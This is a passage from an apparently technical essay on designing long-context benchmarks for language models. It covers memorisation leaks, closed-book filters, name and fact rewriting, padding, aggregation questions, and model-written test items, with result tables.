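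Li and colleagues ran this closed-book test only on the single-paragraph questions. Two of their published examples of two-paragraph questions look easy to guess. One asks which commitment shows how a UN body approaches its goals, and the options are innovation, independence, collaboration and competition. The other asks whether a statement about effectiveness is in paragraph 4 or paragraph 28, after mentioning that paragraph 28 is about climate. Models also averaged 73% on the two-paragraph questions, which Li and colleagues take as a sign that models can combine evidence from different paragraphs. A closed-book run on those questions would show how much of that score comes from guessing.

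In *RECON*, a program invented the case files, so no model could remember them. For 190 of the 1,604 questions (11.8%), at least two of three models still answered correctly without the file. Some of those were lucky guesses, but the rest of the 190 must contain cues. The builders had tried to prevent this by instructing a model to edit the wrong options so that they matched the right one in length, tone and detail, and so that the question itself didn't rule any of them out. They also deduct 0.2 points for a wrong choice among six options, so a blind guess scores zero on average. A model that can rule out two wrong options still gains an average of 0.1 points per guess.

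Closed-book scores are much higher on older multi-hop sets based on Wikipedia. *LastingBench* (Fang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested the versions in LongBench, a widely used suite of long-context tasks. Without any text, GPT-4o gave the exact reference answer to 41% of HotpotQA questions, 35% of 2WikiMultihopQA questions and 27% of MuSiQue questions.

### New texts, private texts and hidden answers

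The simplest way to stop models from answering from memory is to use a text that no model has been trained on, which is why NoCha uses recent novels. This becomes less effective as developers train new models on later data.

*OKBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) renews its texts automatically. GPT-4.1 turns news articles from the past 24 hours into about 2,000 multiple-choice questions, and one set of 2,350 cost $4.21 to write and check. News articles are short, so this is not a long-context benchmark, but a builder could do the same with new reports or court rulings. A new article can still lead to a question about an old fact, which a model could answer without the article. One sample question from February 2025 asks when Pope Francis had part of a lung removed (1957). Human reviewers rejected another that asked when the boxer George Foreman was born.

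Daily questions also make scores hard to compare, since two models tested a week apart get different questions. OKBench therefore gives each set an identifier and asks researchers to share the exact set they used. A set that researchers keep reusing will become less reliable, like any other benchmark, as newer models train on the material it covers.

Confidential documents stay out of training data for longer, but outsiders can't inspect the test items. Some builders publish the texts and questions and withhold only the answers. This stops a developer from training on the answer key, but a model that has memorized the book can still answer without the text. Anyone can also answer the public questions and post the results. Withholding the answers also makes errors in them harder to find. Researchers could correct NarrativeQA's faulty reference answers only because those answers were public.

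Developers can search their own training data for the test texts. For a test on very long books, *Recursive Sparse Attention* (2026) excluded any book whose title, web address or full text matched something in the training data, or that shared certain 50-word or 50-token stretches with it. This and one other exclusion left only nine books. Outsiders can rarely run such a search, and it would miss a study guide that retells the plot in other words.

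### Changing the names

In *∞Bench* (read "InfiniteBench"), Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) used well-known novels but replaced the main characters' names and other prominent names with unrelated ones in the novels, questions and answers. Researchers still use the benchmark. For example, *Recursive Sparse Attention* ran the benchmark's 229 multiple-choice questions on 58 complete novels, with inputs of up to 746,000 tokens.

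Renaming characters works best when the model doesn't have the text, because a question about an unfamiliar "Clara Benn" gives it no way to tell which book she is from. With the text, the model can still recognise the plot, work out Clara's original name and answer from memory. This is a real possibility for the novels Zhang and colleagues used, because they found them through the study-guide sites SparkNotes and CliffsNotes. A low closed-book score on renamed novels therefore doesn't prove that memory won't help once the model has the book.

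Renaming can also make the story inconsistent. If a builder renames the character Odile Marsh to Clara Benn, they also have to change "Miss Marsh", her brother's surname and any initials on her belongings. If they miss one of these, she may seem to be two different characters.

Yuan, Ning and colleagues (2024), in *LV-Eval*, had people do this by hand. Annotators chose names and phrases to replace, applied each replacement to the whole context, the question and the answer, and then reread the context for conflicts. They revised their replacements until no conflicts remained. One set, with 124 questions from HotpotQA and a similar dataset, took 232 replacement rules. Yuan and colleagues then asked these questions without the text, before and after the replacement:

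| Model | Original names, no text | New names, no text |
|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B | 16.1 | 6.1 |
| ChatGLM3-6B | 12.2 | 5.0 |
| Llama 2 7B | 3.5 | 2.4 |

The comparison helps separate the two leaks. If a model without the text can no longer answer a question once the names are replaced, it was probably relying on memory or general knowledge. Any questions it still gets right probably contain cues or have answers that the replacements didn't change.

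Replacement can also turn a true passage into a false one. Yuan and colleagues report that models sometimes noticed the error and insisted on the familiar answer. They reasonably count this as a failure to follow instructions, because the prompt tells the model to rely only on the context. But this means a model can be marked wrong even when it found and understood the passage.

Lenient scoring can also make a model appear to answer without the text. ChatGLM3-6B can take in 32,000 tokens, about an eighth of the longest texts in LV-Eval, so its input should include the evidence for about 12.5% of the questions. On one Chinese set it scored 26.4 by ordinary word overlap. When Yuan and colleagues required key words from the reference answer and ignored common words, its score fell to 8.4. Much of the excess came from matching words that carried no information.

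### Changing the facts

Fang and colleagues go further and change the answer itself. A reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, answers a reworded version of the question, and a search tool uses the model's reasoning to find the passages the model relied on. If the model can answer from those passages alone, the team rewrites them to support a different answer. In the paper's example, the answer changes from Dubai to Mars. A model that relies on the text should then give the new answer rather than the one it remembers.

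In the novel with the letters, such a rewrite might give the defective typewriter to the baker and make the baker the right answer. If the search missed the brother's remark that Odile sent the letters, the rewritten book would contain evidence against both Odile and the baker, and a careful reader could defend either answer.

Fang and colleagues rewrote 61% of the MuSiQue items and 81% of those from 2WikiMultihopQA, but these figures overstate how much DeepSeek-R1 had memorised. The procedure treats an item as leaked if the model answers it without the text, gives the original answer to a question reworded to contradict the original, or has the text but wrongly answers a reworded question with the same meaning. The last condition, as printed, also catches items that are simply hard. Rewording can also change a question's difficulty. On 2WikiMultihopQA, it lowered Qwen3-8B's score from 83%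 to 50%, which Fang and colleagues attribute to memorisation, but raised Phi-4's from 63% to 80%.

The table gives the share of answers that exactly matched the reference:

| Model | HotpotQA, no text | HotpotQA, original | HotpotQA, rewritten | MuSiQue, no text | MuSiQue, original | MuSiQue, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 41% | 69% | 45% | 27% | 51% | 39% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 39% | 72% | 42% | 17% | 57% | 41% |
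| Qwen3-32B | 26% | 64% | 41% | 12% | 35% | 35% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26% | 60% | 41% | 9% | 23% | 33% |

All four models scored lower on the rewritten HotpotQA, as expected if they had been answering partly from memory. But Qwen2.5-7B gained 10 points on the rewritten MuSiQue. Removing the benefit of memory can't raise a score, so the rewritten passages must have been easier for the model to use, perhaps because they state the answer more plainly. The lower HotpotQA scores may also have other causes. Rewritten passages may contradict untouched ones, or a model may be less likely to give an implausible answer, such as that a building is on Mars.

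Fang and colleagues also rewrote the HotpotQA evidence to support a random alternative answer, instead of one chosen to conflict with models' knowledge. Because GPT-4o scored 49% on these items and 45% on the deliberately conflicting ones, they conclude that the conflicting version makes cheating harder. But a remembered answer is wrong in both versions, so the 4-point difference may only show that GPT-4o is less likely to follow stranger texts.

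### Luck and knowledge in a closed-book filter

A closed-book filter removes questions that a model can answer without the text, and leaves the text unchanged. It works best with free-text answers, which a model is unlikely to guess correctly. With four answer options, a model guessing at random is right a quarter of the time, so a filter that tests each question once will discard about a quarter of the questions that do require the text.

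Suppose a builder has 1,000 four-option items. A model knows the answers to 100 of them and gets those right 95% of the time. It guesses on the other 900, which are sound. The expected results of four possible rules are:

| Remove an item if the model is right on | Known items removed, of 100 | Sound items removed, of 900 |
|---|---|---|
| A single attempt | 95 | 225 |
| At least 2 of 3 attempts | 99 | 141 |
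| At least 4 of 5 attempts | 98 | 14 |
| All 5 attempts | 77 | 1 |

With a single attempt, the builder loses more than two sound items for every known one. With five, a guesser gets at least four right with a probability of only

5 × (1/4)⁴ × (3/4) + (1/4)⁵ ≈ 0.016

so the filter can tell most guesses from knowledge.

This calculation assumes that each guess is independent. A model that always picks A when unsure will be right five times out of five whenever A is correct, and the filter will again remove a quarter of the sound items. Li and colleagues found in a sentence-completion task that models favoured the earlier options when they were uncertain. Shuffling the options between attempts solves this problem. Using several models also helps, though they may favour the same options. RECON's single-answer questions have six options, and three models guessing independently would produce at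 least two right answers 7.4% of the time. Luck alone could therefore account for up to 29 of its 392 single-answer questions.

Even five closed-book attempts per question will miss many items with partial cues. If the wording lets a model rule out two of four options, it is right half the time, and a rule that removes items answered correctly in at least four of five attempts will keep the item with a probability of 81%. Such items are easier to detect from the average score across the benchmark. A closed-book average of 35% on a large four-option benchmark, where guessing would give 25%, is a warning sign even if no single question shows signs of having been memorized.

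Filtering questions with a model also makes that model's later closed-book score misleadingly low. Suppose models A and B have each memorized the answers to 100 of 1,000 free-text questions, and 60 of these are the same. A filter that uses only A removes A's 100. On the remaining 900, A scores zero closed-book, but B can still answer 40 from memory. B keeps this advantage when both models get the text, so the filter biases the leaderboard against A. The distortion is greater with four options and a single attempt, because A's preferred option is wrong on every remaining question. A then scores zero, while random guessing would score 25%.

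RECON's closed-book score after filtering, 5.7% for the best of its three filter models, is therefore weak evidence about how other models would score. Builders should rerun the closed-book test with models that weren't used for filtering, including newer ones as they come out.

### Subtracting the closed-book score

A builder could also keep all the questions and, as in Xia's ratio, measure reading by the gain from the text. But two models that read equally well can have very different gains. Suppose a model remembers a share c of the answers and succeeds in reading the answer to a share r of the others. Then

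score with text = c + (1 − c) × r

gain from text = (1 − c) × r

Suppose two models each use the text to answer two-thirds of the questions they can't answer from memory. The first remembers 40% of the answers, so it scores 80% with the text and gains 40 points. The second remembers 10%, so it scores 70% and gains 60 points. Dividing each gain by the share of questions the model fails closed-book recovers the two-thirds, but only if memory doesn't help on those questions.

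Memory often helps a model answer questions that it can't answer from memory alone. A model may have forgotten who sent the letters to the mayor in a novel but remember that a typewriter gives the sender away. With the novel in its context, it can look for typewriters, while a model new to the story has to notice one broken R among 100,000 tokens. Both models fail the closed-book test, so subtracting closed-book scores makes their success look like the result of reading alone. General knowledge causes the same difficulty. A model that knows medicine will understand a clinical guideline better, and it is hard to say whether that advantage should count as memory or reading.

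The text can also make a model miss questions it would otherwise answer correctly. On the renamed HotpotQA questions, Yi-6B scored 6.1 with no text, 23.6 with 16,000 words, and 2.0 with 256,000 words, which exceeded its input limit. Adding the text raised its score by 17.5 points at the shorter length and lowered it by 4.1 at the longer one, although the questions and the evidence were the same.

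Finally, a model may remember a book only after seeing some of its text. "Who sent the letters to the mayor?" could be about many novels, and a model may recognise the right one only from its opening chapter. Giving the title in the closed-book prompt makes the comparison fairer. Changing the sender in the book is a more direct check, because a model that answers from memory will still name Odile, the original sender.

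## Does a longer context make a question need more of it?

Suppose a question asks who sent the anonymous letters in a novel, and the evidence is in two passages about a typewriter that total about 300 tokens. A benchmark builder could cut the novel down to the 1,000 tokens around those passages, or join it to nine other novels to reach a million tokens. Answering the question would require the same 300 tokens either way, though their share of the text would fall from 30% to 0.03%. Adding text makes the evidence harder to find, but it gives the model more to reason about only if the question depends on the added text.

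### Where the length comes from

*Too Long, Didn't Model* (Hamilton, Hicke and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on 40 novels, from under 32,000 tokens to over 128,000. The models had to summarise each story, say where each character was last seen and estimate how much time passes. Some prompts covered only the first quarter, half or three-quarters of the chapters, so the models didn't need the rest of the book. Removing it improved scores on those prompts, especially for short portions of long novels.

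These scores measure how closely a model's answer about a whole novel matches its own answers about single chapters, so a consistent mistake does not lower them. Hamilton and colleagues conclude that no model keeps a stable understanding above 64,000 tokens. But GPT-4.1's summaries scored 0.80 on the shortest novels and 0.82 on the longest, and only its scores for locations and elapsed time fell. The short and long novels are also different stories, so differences in score may not be due to length alone.

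A benchmark builder can lengthen the context without changing the question by padding a short item with unrelated text or restoring its full source. DocFinQA does the latter for questions about company reports, replacing extracts of under 700 words with the complete reports, which average about 123,000 words. *Beyond Context Length* (Qin, Barker and colleagues, 2026) lists it among benchmarks that test reasoning over long texts and not just retrieval. But the short items already required the same reasoning, since the calculation still uses the same figures from the same extract. The full report mostly adds distracting information, such as the same figure for other years or divisions. It may also repeat the evidence elsewhere, and a question that was clear beside one extract ("What was the change in revenue?") may be ambiguous in the whole report.

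Benchmark builders can also lengthen the context by joining many documents. Each added document brings more evidence if the question concerns all of them, but if it concerns only one, the others are distractors, as when Banerjee and colleagues put each Qasper paper among ten others.

| Source of length | What stays the same as the text grows | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Longer and shorter novels | The type of question | The story, the evidence and the answer |
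| Unrelated padding | Question, evidence and answer | The amount of irrelevant text |
| Return to the full source | Question and labelled evidence | The amount of related text, which may repeat the evidence |
| Joined documents, question about one | Question and evidence | The number of similar documents |
| Joined documents, question about all | The wording of the question | The evidence and usually the answer |

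### Short items in long padding

*RULER* (Hsieh, Sun and colleagues, 2024) generates tests of 4,000 to 128,000 tokens. In the simplest, one sentence hidden among essays gives a "magic number" for a certain word, and the question asks for that number. Harder versions hide several such sentences with different words and numbers, and in the hardest the whole text is made of them. Another task takes questions from SQuAD and mixes the paragraph that holds the answer with random paragraphs from the same dataset. Most SQuAD questions can be answered from a single sentence, and extending the text to 128,000 tokens with other paragraphs doesn't change that.

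Two of RULER's tasks require more of the text than finding a single hidden sentence. In one, a chain of assignments is scattered through the text (X1 = 12345, X2 = X1, X3 = X2), and the model must list every variable equal to 12345. In the other, the model must find the most common words in a long list, so the evidence grows with the list. Nearly all of the 17 models that Hsieh and colleagues tested in 2024 found the single hidden sentence almost perfectly, but nearly all got much worse on the harder tasks as the text grew.

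*BABILong* (Kuratov, Bulatov and colleagues, 2024) hides the sentences of short puzzles in books. In one puzzle, Mary picks up the milk and then goes to the hallway, and the question is where the milk is. A search tool may find the sentence about the milk but miss the one about the hallway, which doesn't mention milk.

Kuratov and colleagues also ran the puzzles without any book text. Even then, only GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro reached 85% on puzzles that needed two facts. Length alone therefore doesn't explain the other models' failures on these puzzles in long texts. The much-quoted estimate by Kuratov and colleagues that popular models effectively used only 10–20% of their context also dates from 2024.

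### What happens when only the length changes

Levy, Jacoby and Goldberg (2024) ran a controlled test in *Same Task, More Tokens*, using 300 true-or-false items that each depend on two facts. In one item, the facts are that Julie Baker is younger than Julian Barton and that Samantha Arnold is younger than Julie Baker, and the question is whether Samantha is younger than Julian. They expanded each fact into a paragraph and padded the items from about 250 tokens to 3,000. The average accuracy of five models fell from 92% to 68%.

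The drop is steeper than it looks, because a guess is right half the time. If the models guessed on every item they couldn't solve, the share they solved fell from 84% to 36%. This correction is rough, because the models sometimes gave no answer, which counted as wrong, and leaned towards "false" on longer inputs.

Levy and colleagues also padded the items with only copies of the two key paragraphs. Accuracy still fell with length even though the models had no irrelevant text to search through, but for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 it fell less than with irrelevant padding.

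Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tried to rule out failure to find the evidence. They put the evidence first, then filler, then the question, using school maths problems, multiple-choice exam questions, programming tasks and sums of three numbers from a list of 50. In a separate run, they asked the model to recite the evidence and the question word for word. With exam questions extended to 30,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B recited both perfectly in 970 of 1,000 cases, but its accuracy was 24.2% lower than on the short versions.

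They then replaced the filler with blank spaces, and finally masked it, which means that the model could not draw on the added tokens at all. The masked version differs from the short one only in the distance between evidence and question. Accuracy still fell:

| Task | Llama 3.1 8B, short | Llama 3.1 8B, 30,000 masked tokens | Mistral 7B, short | Mistral 7B, 30,000 masked tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
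| Sums of three numbers | 97.0% | 47.0% | 66.0% | 32.0% |
| School maths | 86.1% | 66.5% | 64.5% | 49.4% |
| Exam questions | 62.8% | 41.7% | 53.8% | 42.0% |
| Programming | 57.3% | 7.3% | 34.8% | 26.9% |

The paper's summary reports losses of 13.9% to 85% across its experiments, which suggests a more general effect than its results support. With 30,000 blank spaces, GPT-4o lost between 0 and 7 points depending on the task, and Gemini 2.0 gained 6 points on the maths problems. Du and colleagues didn't run the recitation test on these larger models. Reciting a passage on request also doesn't prove that a model uses it when solving the problem. A further experiment partly resolves this doubt, since Mistral's maths score at about 26,000 tokens rose from 35.5% to 66.7% when it copied out the evidence and then solved the problem in a new, short prompt.

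Newer models also lose accuracy. In *Reasoning Shift* (2026), irrelevant context lowered scores on olympiad-style maths problems by 9% for gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2 Thinking, 12% for Qwen3.5-27B and 15% for Gemini 3 Flash Preview. The models also used up to 74% fewer reasoning tokens on average for the same problems. Less reasoning may explain the lower scores, but finding the two together doesn't prove it.

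A padded benchmark can become harder without its questions needing more of the text. If a model scores 90% at 4,000 tokens and 60% at 128,000, the drop is good evidence of a weakness with long inputs, but it doesn't show whether the questions require reading much of the text.

### Position and look-alikes

The position of the evidence also affects the score. In Levy and colleagues' tests, most models did better when the two key paragraphs were next to each other than when padding separated them, and often did best when both came at the end. Some did worse when the paragraphs were in the middle. But position doesn't account for the whole loss. When Du and colleagues put all the blank space first, then the evidence, then the question, accuracy still fell by up to 20% for Llama and 17% for Mistral.

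When a benchmark builder adds padding around the evidence, they can place the evidence at different positions and average the results, as NoLiMa does. In a real document, the evidence has a fixed position, which tends to vary with the type of information. Secrets in a novel tend to come out late, while the main figures in an annual report tend to appear near the front, so comparing early and late evidence also compares different kinds of question.

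Levy and colleagues found that padding made of book extracts usually lowered performance more than paragraphs taken from other items of the same task, although they had expected padding that resembled the evidence to be worse. But they had removed any paragraph that mentioned the people or things in the key paragraphs, so the similar padding never contained a rival answer. In RULER's harder versions, every look-alike sentence contains a number that would be right for some other word. The novel could include both kinds of distractor, such as a description of a typewriter repair shop, which only resembles the evidence, and a baker whose typewriter prints a faint R, who would be a second suspect. A rival like the baker forces the model to compare details, but the builder must then make sure the question still has only one defensible answer.

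### Questions whose evidence grows with the text

Aggregation questions, which require counting, sorting or comparing many facts, are the main way to make questions require more reading as the text gets longer. In *SciTrek*, Li, Gurung and colleagues (2025) join complete scientific articles into contexts of 64,000 to 1 million tokens and store each collection's titles, authors and references in a database. They fill in a template to produce a database query, run it to get the answer, and have a language model put the query into plain English. The model then turns the English back into a query, and they keep the question only if both queries give the same result.

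One of their questions asks how many articles in a collection are cited by others in it but cite none of them. Suppose that a collection has five articles. A cites C and D, B cites C, and E neither cites nor is cited. The query makes two lists:

- articles that cite another in the collection: A, B
- articles that another in the collection cites: C, D

It then counts the articles on the second list but not the first, which are C and D, so the answer is 2. A model that gets only the text has to look for every article in the reference list of every other one, which takes 5 × 4 = 20 checks. If it misses that A cites D, it will answer 1. But if it misses that B cites C, it will still answer 2 because A also cites C, so even a correct answer doesn't guarantee that the model found every citation.

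SciTrek's longest contexts average 46 articles, which would take 46 × 45 = 2,070 checks. Small error rates compound quickly over many facts. If a model handles each fact correctly 99% of the time, independently of the others, it will get every fact right 90% of the time with 10 facts, 61% with 50 and 13% with 200.

Li and colleagues also gave models the database tables instead of the articles. The tables average only about 2,000 tokens. These are the shares of exactly correct answers, with each column named after the length of the full articles:

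| Model | Articles, 64,000 | Articles, 128,000 | Tables, 64,000 | Tables, 128,000 | Tables, 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 61.0% | 46.5% | 95.2% | 87.8% | 72.6% |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking | 53.3% | 42.0% | 92.3% | 86.2% | 61.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41.7% | 26.0% | 91.7% | 83.5% | 31.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 21.1% | 11.7% | 69.3% | 53.8% | 16.1% |

o4-mini answered 87.8% of the questions correctly from the tables, so most of its difficulty at 128,000 tokens came from getting the facts out of the articles. But scores on the tables also fell steadily as the collections grew, even though the tables stay short compared with the articles. Larger collections add rows to count and compare, which padding doesn't do. Qin and colleagues found a related pattern across 17 sources of questions, where longer contexts hurt performance sharply when the evidence was widely dispersed but only a little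 when it was in one place.

*CorpusQA* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses company reports and documents about universities and property, in contexts of up to 10 million tokens. For documents without ready-made data, three language models extract values such as earnings per share, and the builders keep a value only if a clear majority of the attempts agree. They put the values into one table and query it to get the answer. To find which companies report basic earnings per share above their diluted earnings per share, for example, the query selects each row where the first number is higher. The model being tested gets the original documents but not the table.

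Lu and colleagues call the answers 100% accurate. They had people check 2,000 extracted records, and a second review found the models correct in every disagreement. However, a language model also translates each question into a query, and they didn't check the translations this way. SciTrek's method of starting from the query and checking the English against it is safer, though not perfect. When three people answered each of 120 SciTrek questions from the tables, the majority answer matched the database's answer for 83.3% of the questions.

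In Lu and colleagues' tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 80.2% at 128,000 tokens and 50.7% at 1 million. Theologitis, Light and colleagues (2026) later reported, in *Realize What Matters*, about 70% for Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code with the model Claude Sonnet 5. Their own system, R3Con, scored 70.6% with a much smaller open model. R3Con summarises what each document contributes to the question, puts the facts into a table or another structure, and queries it with code. The two papers' scores aren't directly comparable because they used different judge models.

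### Must every document matter?

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Leave No Document Behind*, built the Loong benchmark so that ignoring any document would lead to a wrong answer. Its items average 11 documents. For financial reports, GPT-4o extracted the values of chosen attributes, and the builders wrote or generated questions from those values instead of from the full text. For legal cases and academic papers, they used existing court categories and citation records.

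Not all the items meet the aim. In 250 of them, the evidence is in one document and the others are noise. In another type, the model has to find the highest or lowest value, as in "Which company has the highest non-current assets?" A reader has to check all the reports to be sure of the answer, but a model that skips one of 11 at random will still name the right company ten times out of 11. A question that required ranking all the companies by their assets would reveal the omission every time.

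The table compares the share of fully correct answers from the best model overall in 2024 with that of R3Con, which scored highest of the systems that Theologitis and colleagues tested on Loong. HippoRAG2 is one of their comparison systems, which retrieves passages with the help of a graph:

| Task | Items | Gemini 1.5 Pro, 2024 | HippoRAG2, 2026 | R3Con, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a fact in one document | 250 | 56% | 46.7% | 66.0% |
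| Compare values across documents | 300 | 27% | 13.3% | 50.0% |
| Sort facts or documents into groups | 641 | 9% | 0.4% | 23.3% |
| Follow a chain through documents | 409 | 37% | 0.3% | 33.7% |
| All | 1,600 | 27% | 10.1% | 37.4% |

Different judges scored the results from the two years, and the 2026 systems ran on a small open model, so the last column doesn't show the limit of current AI. The contrast within the HippoRAG2 column is more informative. HippoRAG2 found nearly half of the single facts but almost never grouped or chained evidence correctly. Most of Loong therefore can't be solved by picking out a few passages, though its builders' claim that every document is needed is too strong.

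### Bookkeeping or understanding?

One objection to aggregation questions is that counting authors in 46 articles tests bookkeeping more than understanding, since a short program can do such counting without understanding anything. Li and colleagues concede that SciTrek's questions concern surface details and that people might not naturally ask some of them. They reply that a model that can't keep track of such easily identified facts is unlikely to succeed at deeper analysis. That reasoning is doubtful at least for people, because a reader can understand a novel very well without knowing how many letters the mayor received.

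Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues (2025), in *Oolong*, add a small act of judgement to each step. One half of their benchmark consists of long lists of short texts, such as phone messages or reviews, each with a date and a user number. A question might ask how many of the messages are spam. The list doesn't say which ones are, so the model has to classify every message before it can count. Near misses earn partial credit:

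score = 0.75^|correct count − model's count|

An answer off by one scores 0.75, and one off by five scores 0.24. Across the whole benchmark, most models scored below 50% at 128,000 tokens.

Judging each text was the easy part. When Bertsch and colleagues wrote the correct label beside every text, the four models they tested gained only 0.8 to 10.9 points. Some failures had little to do with either judging or counting. At 256,000 tokens, Gemini 3 Pro used up its output limit while reasoning on 45% of the questions and returned nothing. GPT-5.2 attempted only 32% of the questions and got 52.8% of those right, or about 17% of the total. GPT-5 was less accurate on the questions it attempted (44.5%), but it attempted 83% of them and so got about 37% of the total right.

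Bertsch and colleagues also consider the objection that a system could classify the texts one at a time and add up the results with code. They answer that hidden-fact tests can be split up in the same way, and that people do upload whole files and ask about them. This is a good defence of the questions as a realistic task. But researchers should report with each score whether the model could use code to count, because this matters to anyone who wants to know what a model can do within its context.

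The better argument for aggregation questions is that they have exact answers that depend on much of the text. On CorpusQA, Gemini 2.5 Pro with a search tool scored 55.9% at 128,000 tokens but only 17.4% at 1 million, where the same model scored 50.7% when it read the whole text. Search did fairly well on the shorter texts, probably because they contain few documents. Each document has at least 10,240 tokens, so at most nine fit into the average context of 92,500 tokens, and one table from each may be enough to answer the question.

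Counting can also require interpretation. The other half of Oolong uses transcripts of a televised role-playing game and takes its answers from fans' records of every dice roll and spell. Players chat, return to earlier events and sometimes revise what happened, so a model has to work out which mentions count. Theologitis and colleagues ask how many people Dracula kills on the voyage to England and during his stay there, and who they were. The ship's log lists five hands, two mates, a cook and the captain, nine in all, and reports them disappearing one by one. In the last entry, the captain says he will tie his hands to the wheel, and a newspaper later describes an unidentified corpse lashed to the helm. A reader has to connect these two passages to include the captain in the count, and has to recognise the "tall, thin man" on board as Dracula to attribute any of the nine deaths to him.

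R3Con found all 13 of Dracula's victims, and the nine other systems in the comparison missed some. The researchers chose this single question, about a very famous book, to illustrate their method. No database lists the victims, so someone has to read the novel and decide who counts as one. SciTrek and CorpusQA avoid that work by asking about things a table can hold.

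## What changes when language models write or select the questions?

Having someone read the whole text, as the *Dracula* question requires, takes time and money. Bai, Tu and colleagues (2024) spent over two months and 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) on the 503 questions of *LongBench v2*. Its texts average 104,000 words, about seven hours of reading at 250 words a minute. People tire and overlook things well before the end. Benchmark builders therefore give part of the work to language models. Some have models try the questions people wrote and reject the easy ones. Others have models draft the questions and ask people to correct them.

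### How LongBench v2 rejects easy questions

Bai and colleagues recruited 97 people who had or were studying for a degree at a leading university. Each uploaded documents they had read or used, such as novels, papers or user guides, and wrote a question with four options, the answer and the evidence for it. The guidelines ruled out simple lookups. They also ruled out questions that require counting many things, even though counting is one of the surest ways to make a question depend on the whole text.

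Three fast models (GPT-4o mini, GLM-4-Air and GLM-4-Flash) then tried each question. If all three answered correctly, the writer had to make the question harder. Otherwise it went to one of 24 reviewers, who could search the files. A question went back to its writer if the reviewer got it right within three minutes. After 15 minutes, reviewers could reply that they didn't know. They saw the writer's answer and evidence only after responding, and then judged whether that answer was correct. Reviewers rejected 4% of submissions as unsuitable, 7% as too easy and 4% because the writer's answer was wrong.

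In a final check, the researchers judged 68 of 70 sampled answers fully correct. They estimate an error rate of about 3%, but the sample is so small that the true rate could be as high as 10%. They also checked the answers against the writers' own evidence, but that wouldn't reveal a conflicting passage elsewhere in the text.

The reviewers' answers also serve as the human baseline, which is 53.7%, compared with 25% for guessing. In 15 minutes a person can read about 3,750 words, and the median text has 54,000, so the baseline mostly measures how well people search an unfamiliar document. It is also slightly too low, because the benchmark excludes questions that reviewers answered correctly within three minutes. These made up 7% of submissions, and counting them as correct answers would raise the baseline to about 57%. The best model at the time, OpenAI's o1-preview, scored 57.7%, almost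 the same as this adjusted baseline, though Bai and colleagues describe it as surpassing human experts. GPT-4o scored 50.1%, the highest of the models that answered without reasoning first.

*A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) gives more recent scores for open models: 64.6% for Qwen3.5, 63.8% for GLM-5.1 and 62.2% for A.X K2. The highest and lowest of these differ by only 12 questions. The report also notes that 87 of the 503 items contain Chinese characters, although Bai and colleagues describe the data as entirely English. Without those items, A.X K2 moves from third to second. Recent scores are hard to find. *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) examined the documentation of four leading models and found a LongBench v2 result for only one, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whose base version scored 51.5%.

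The procedure selects difficult questions, but a question can be difficult without needing much of the text. Qwen2.5-72B scored about 4 points higher with 32,000 tokens of retrieved pieces than with as much of the text as fitted into its 128,000-token window. Bai and colleagues conclude that retrieval alone can't solve the benchmark, partly because GPT-4o did best with the largest selection of pieces. But that selection was about 128,000 tokens, and more than half of the texts are each short enough to fit in it whole, so it barely tested retrieval.

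### Models draft and people correct

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) had models write the questions for *LongBench Pro*, a benchmark of 1,500 items in English and Chinese with texts of 8,000 to 256,000 tokens. For each document, they asked five models (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3.2 and a Qwen3 model) for three candidate items apiece, each with a reference answer, the reasons for its design and a worked solution.

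An annotator checked the candidates and chose the best one, editing it if necessary. An item counted as challenging if at least one of the five models got it wrong. If no candidate was good enough, the annotator moved on to another document, so the benchmark probably has fewer of the documents for which models write poor questions.

A worked solution saves time because the annotator can go straight to the passages it mentions, but it doesn't include passages the model missed. Suppose the question is how many letters the mayor in a novel received, and the solution lists six when there were seven. An annotator who checks only the passages mentioned can confirm all six letters without discovering that the answer is wrong.

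Chen and colleagues therefore collected answers from five models for every finished item. Two annotators independently checked each part of the reference answer, then searched the models' answers for anything the reference lacked. If either found a problem, an expert decided whether to rebuild the item. This procedure will probably catch the seventh letter if at least one of the models found it. In an audit of 300 items, 97.3% of the answers were fully correct, and the rest had only minor errors.

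They also compared three ways of building items on the same 50 documents. Three experts rated the results from 0 to 1:

| Who built the items | Average quality | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 0.948 | Answers with parts missing |
| Models alone | 0.896 | Invented answers and easier questions |
| Models drafting, people correcting | 0.961 | – |

The combined method scored only 0.013 higher than people alone, while the reported spread around each average is about 0.04. Its advantage in speed is clearer, since the time people needed rose steeply with text length when they worked alone but slowly when they had model drafts.

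People working alone scored lowest for correct answers because they tended to leave parts out. This is a good reason to have models look for omissions, but people can still write the questions.

### Do models write questions that suit models?

A language model is unlikely to write questions about details that models tend to overlook. If it misreads a passage, its reference answer will contain the same mistake.

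Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025) tested model-written questions in *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?* They had GPT-4 Turbo write new versions of two tests with short Wikipedia passages: DROP, which involves reasoning about quantities, and CondaQA, which involves negation. Researchers in the field often thought that the model's questions followed the guidelines better than the human ones. But models found them easier. These are the scores on DROP, measured by word overlap:

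| Model | Questions by people | Questions by GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 59.3 | 81.8 |
| GPT-4o | 61.7 | 84.8 |
| o3-mini | 74.3 | 90.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50.5 | 74.6 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 57.9 | 75.8 |

GPT-4 Turbo gained 22.5 points on the questions it wrote, but Llama gained 24.1 on the same questions, so there is no sign that writing them gave GPT-4 Turbo an advantage. Gill and colleagues, however, cite earlier work in which models scored higher on questions they had written themselves. Filtering may also explain part of the gain, since the researchers kept only generated questions that one of them considered valid and that at least two of three people answered the same way.

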